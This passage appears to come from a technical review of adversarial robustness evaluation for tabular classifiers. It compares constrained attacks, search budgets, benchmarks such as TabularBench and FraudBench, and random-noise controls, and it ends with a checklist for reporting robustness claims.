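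A selection of the 2024 results shows why the combination helps. These are robust accuracies in per cent, with an L2 budget of 0.5:

| Table and network | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| LCLD, VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| WIDS, TabTransformer | 75.5 | 48.0 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CTU, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| CTU, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
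| CTU, STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

On CTU, the botnet table with 360 rules, the gradient attack CAPGD had no effect on any of the five networks. A tester using only a gradient attack would have called TabNet almost perfectly robust, although the genetic search fooled it on every row. On WIDS, the gradient attack worked better than the genetic search against all five networks, and on URL and LCLD the results were mixed.

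CAA reduced robust accuracy to the lowest or joint lowest level in 19 of 20 settings, but it misses some vulnerable rows. On LCLD, STG's robust accuracy was 38.5% at a budget of 1 but 48.9% at a budget of 5, so CAA missed at least a tenth of the rows at the larger budget.

Results also depend on details beyond the name of the attack. Simonetto and colleagues reported in 2023 that CPGD reduced RLN's accuracy on URL from 94.4% to 21.7%. In the 2024 paper, the same attack, again with a budget of 0.5 and ten iterations, reduced the accuracy of a network that also started at 94.4% only to 92.8%. According to the formula in both papers, the step size starts at a tenth of the budget and, with these settings, shrinks tenfold at every iteration. All ten steps together would then cover about a ninth of the budget, which fits the 92.8% result much better than the 21.7% result.

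### Distance budget and search budget

The distance budget limits how far the attacker may move a row, while the search budget limits how much work the attack may do to find a good move. In their 2023 paper, Simonetto and colleagues varied the second and kept the first fixed. They ran MOEVA with different numbers of generations and of offspring per generation, whose product is the number of calls to the model. These are the robust accuracies of RLN, in per cent:

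| Generations × offspring | Calls | URL, adversarially trained | LCLD, ordinary training | CTU, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 2,500 | 83.4 | 1.7 | 96.4 |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 56.3 | 0.6 | 94.0 |
| 100 × 200 | 20,000 | 43.1 | 4.2 | 30.3 |
| 200 × 100 | 20,000 | 42.4 | 5.3 | 24.1 |
| 200 × 200 | 40,000 | 40.3 | 7.6 | 1.0 |

The model, the rows and the permitted changes are the same in each column, so the true robust accuracy is constant and only the quality of the test changes. On URL, a developer who stopped at 2,500 calls would have reported twice the robust accuracy of one who made 40,000. The paper's text says the accuracy halves between 100 × 100 and 200 × 200, but the fall from 56.3% to 40.3% is less than a third.

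The URL figures level off after 20,000 calls. This could mean that few vulnerable rows remain, or that this type of search can't find any more. A plateau can be misleading, though. In the CTU column, RLN's figure hardly changed between 2,500 and 10,000 calls, then collapsed at 20,000.

On LCLD, the longer searches did slightly worse than the one with 10,000 calls. The best estimate for this network is still 0.6% or lower, because the shorter search's successes count too.

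The search budget belongs in the threat model only if it reflects a real limit on the attacker. A lender could reasonably assume that nobody can submit 40,000 versions of one loan application, and could state a limit of ten. But an attacker who has the training data can search on a surrogate for as long as they like, and one who has a copy of the model can query it freely. A small search budget only weakens a test against these attackers.

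### TabularBench

Benchmarks fix the attack and its settings so that results from different models are comparable. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *TabularBench*, a benchmark from 2024, applied CAA to more than 200 networks. They used five designs and five tables (the four above and one of malware), with and without adversarial training and artificial extra rows. The published results don't cover boosted trees or foundation models. These are the results for URL without extra rows, in per cent:

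| Network | Ordinary training: no attack | Ordinary training: CAA | Adversarial training: no attack | Adversarial training: CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6 | 8.9 | 93.9 | 56.7 |
| RLN | 94.4 | 10.8 | 95.2 | 56.2 |
| VIME | 92.5 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 69.8 |
| STG | 93.3 | 58.0 | 94.3 | 90.0 |
| TabNet | 93.4 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 91.8 |

With ordinary training, the networks differ by less than 2 points in accuracy but by almost 50 points in robust accuracy, so choosing a model by accuracy alone would not select for robustness. Adversarial training helped all five networks on this table, TabNet the most.

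TabNet's results on other datasets are a reason for caution, however. After adversarial training, it correctly classified 98.4% of the WIDS rows tested, up from 79.8%, but none of the LCLD rows and 0.2% of the CTU rows. The benchmark tests only the class an attacker would want to escape. The large changes in both directions suggest that the training made TabNet favour one class or the other. Favouring the tested class raises both accuracy and robust accuracy, but it also causes false alarms on the other class, which these figures leave out.

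Every network kept a robust accuracy of at least 92% on the malware table, but this is weak evidence of robustness. The table has 24,222 columns, so an attacker who spreads an L2 budget of 0.5 evenly can change each column by only 0.003. A search in so many dimensions can also easily miss adversarial examples that exist within the budget.

Simonetto and colleagues also compared attacks that respect the feasibility rules with attacks that ignore them. For networks with ordinary training, they found no relation between robustness to the two kinds of attack, so ranking models by unconstrained attacks may lead to selecting the wrong model. Cutmix, the simplest of the methods for adding rows, came first most often, in 7 of 20 combinations of table and network. It swaps half the columns between two rows of the same class.

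The benchmark's paper acknowledges that it includes no adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed around the particular defence. A developer who tunes a defence until CAA fails may therefore have exploited a weakness in CAA rather than made the model robust. Others can test for this by submitting new attacks, which the benchmark accepts along with new models.

### Random noise as a control

An attack may have a high success rate because it found a direction in which the model is weak, or because the model misclassifies rows after almost any change of that size. To distinguish these causes, Nassiri and colleagues added random noise to the same rows, with the same limit on each column.

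For each model under attack they trained a surrogate, a neural network with two hidden layers, to reproduce the model's output probabilities. This requires query access as well as data. They then ran 50 steps of PGD on the surrogate and tried the changed rows on the real model, using only rows that it had classified correctly. The L∞ budgets ranged from 0.05 to 0.50 standard deviations. The noise moved each column by a random amount between −ε and ε. The gap between the two success rates measures what the attack adds:

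| Model | CIC-IDS2017 | N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | largest gap 38.0 points, at ε = 0.20 | largest gap 54.3 points, at ε = 0.30 |
| TabICL | 35.1 points at ε = 0.05, 0.6 at ε = 0.50 | 0.1 points at ε = 0.05, 51.4 at ε = 0.50 |
| XGBoost | largest gap 38.5 points, at ε = 0.30 | largest gap 52.0 points, at ε = 0.10 |

N-BaIoT contains traffic from household devices, some of them infected by botnets. Each figure is an average over five trials.

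As the budget grows on CIC-IDS2017, noise alone comes to fool TabICL about as often as the attack does, so the gap between the two rates almost disappears. The model doesn't become more robust. This is worse for the operator than a large gap, because an attacker needs no surrogate or skill, and ordinary measurement errors of that size could cause the same mistakes. A gap near zero can also mean that neither the attack nor the noise succeeds often, so a report should include both rates and not only the difference.

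Against XGBoost on N-BaIoT at a budget of 0.50, the attack succeeded on 64.7% of rows and noise succeeded on 26.1%. Optimising the direction made a difference, but noise alone achieved about two fifths of the attack's success rate.

The comparison with random noise slightly favours PGD. Uniform noise between −ε and ε moves each column by ε/2 on average, whereas PGD can move every column by the full ε. For the 75 columns of CIC-IDS2017 and a budget of 0.50, typical noise has an L2 length of 2.5, while the largest permitted change has a length of 4.3. Part of the gap may therefore come from the size of PGD's changes rather than how well they are chosen. Noise that moves every column by exactly ε, up or down at random, would remove this difference in size.

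Nassiri and colleagues also found that each surrogate agreed with its model on about 98–99% of unchanged rows, which they treat as evidence of a good match. But all three models were more than 99% accurate on these tables, so any accurate surrogate would have agreed with them about as often. The success of the transferred attacks is better evidence that the surrogates were useful.

Both the attack and the noise could change every column, with no rules connecting the columns. A changed row might therefore contain an average packet size that contradicts its totals. For this reason, the paper describes its results as a weakness of the models in feature space and doesn't claim that anyone could send such traffic.

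### The same attack under different protocols

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, tested how much the treatment of feasibility rules affects the result. They attacked a small neural network with CAPGD, always with an L∞ budget of 0.1 and ten steps, and changed only what happened to invalid rows. In the first version they ignored the rules during the attack and filtered out invalid rows afterwards. In the second they repaired the main rules after every step. In the third they also froze the columns that a real attacker could not change. These are the numbers of valid rows with a changed prediction, averaged over three runs:

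| Table | Filter afterwards | Repair at every step | Repair and frozen columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD (loans) | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On LCLD, an attacker who recalculates the monthly instalment after every step succeeds on about 8% of the test rows, even though the network looks safe on all three tables with filtering. The instalment must follow from the amount, the interest rate and the term, so an attack that changes these columns separately almost always breaks the formula.

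Freezing columns removes options, so it can't help the best possible attack, but it raised this attack's measured success on LCLD because more of the altered rows were valid. The attack changed about 2,830 predictions without frozen columns and about as many with them, while the share that were valid rose from 73% to 100%. The repair step fixes only the instalment formula, so an attack that can change every column still breaks other rules.

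On IEEE-CIS, freezing columns stopped nearly all the attacks that repair had made possible. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the network trained on this dataset relies mostly on columns the attacker can't control. These two tables support their argument that whether a record is valid is a separate question from whether the attacker can create it.

The protocol also changed which model came out best. Zeng and colleagues attacked three models on IEEE-CIS with Square Attack and scored how well each still ranked fraudulent payments above legitimate ones, on a scale from 0 to 1:

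| Model | Rules ignored | Invalid rows filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.109 | 0.432 |
| Ensemble | 0.063 | 0.516 |
| XGBoost | 0.037 | 0.548 |

The order reverses completely, but the second column may not measure robustness well. Without an attack, the neural network scores 0.433, almost the same as after filtering, and the two scores are also close on LCLD and Sparkov. In the CAPGD test on IEEE-CIS, no valid changed rows remained, yet the score after filtering was exactly 0.433, the same as without an attack. The software therefore probably put the original rows back instead of leaving them out. If so, the filtered ranking mostly reflects how well the models perform without an attack.

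### What a robustness claim has to state

For someone else to repeat a test and interpret its result, the claim needs these items:

- the trained model, its preprocessing and, for a foundation model, the exact version and the rows in its context;
- the rows tested, including their class, whether the model had classified them correctly, and its error rate on the other classes;
- the attacker's goal, with the chosen label if there is one, and whether success means a wrong label or any change of label;
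- the attacker's access to the training data, the model and the feasibility rules, and any limit on queries;
- the norm, the scaling and the data behind it, the encoding of categories, and the results at several budgets;
- the columns that can change, the rules, and whether the attack enforced them at each step or a filter applied them afterwards;
- the treatment of invalid rows in the final count;
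- the attacks and the version of the software, with the number of steps, step sizes, starting points, random seeds and surrogates;
- the success rate of random noise within the same budget;
- the counts behind each percentage, the variation between runs, and the number of rows that a proof covers.

In the worked example, the lender might find that an attacker with the full training table and no access to the model got 120 of 1,000 correctly declined applicants approved. The attacker changed min-max-scaled income and savings by an L2 distance of at most 0.1, and random noise succeeded for 15 applicants. If the lender has certificates for 700 of the remaining 880, the number of vulnerable applicants is between 120 and 300.
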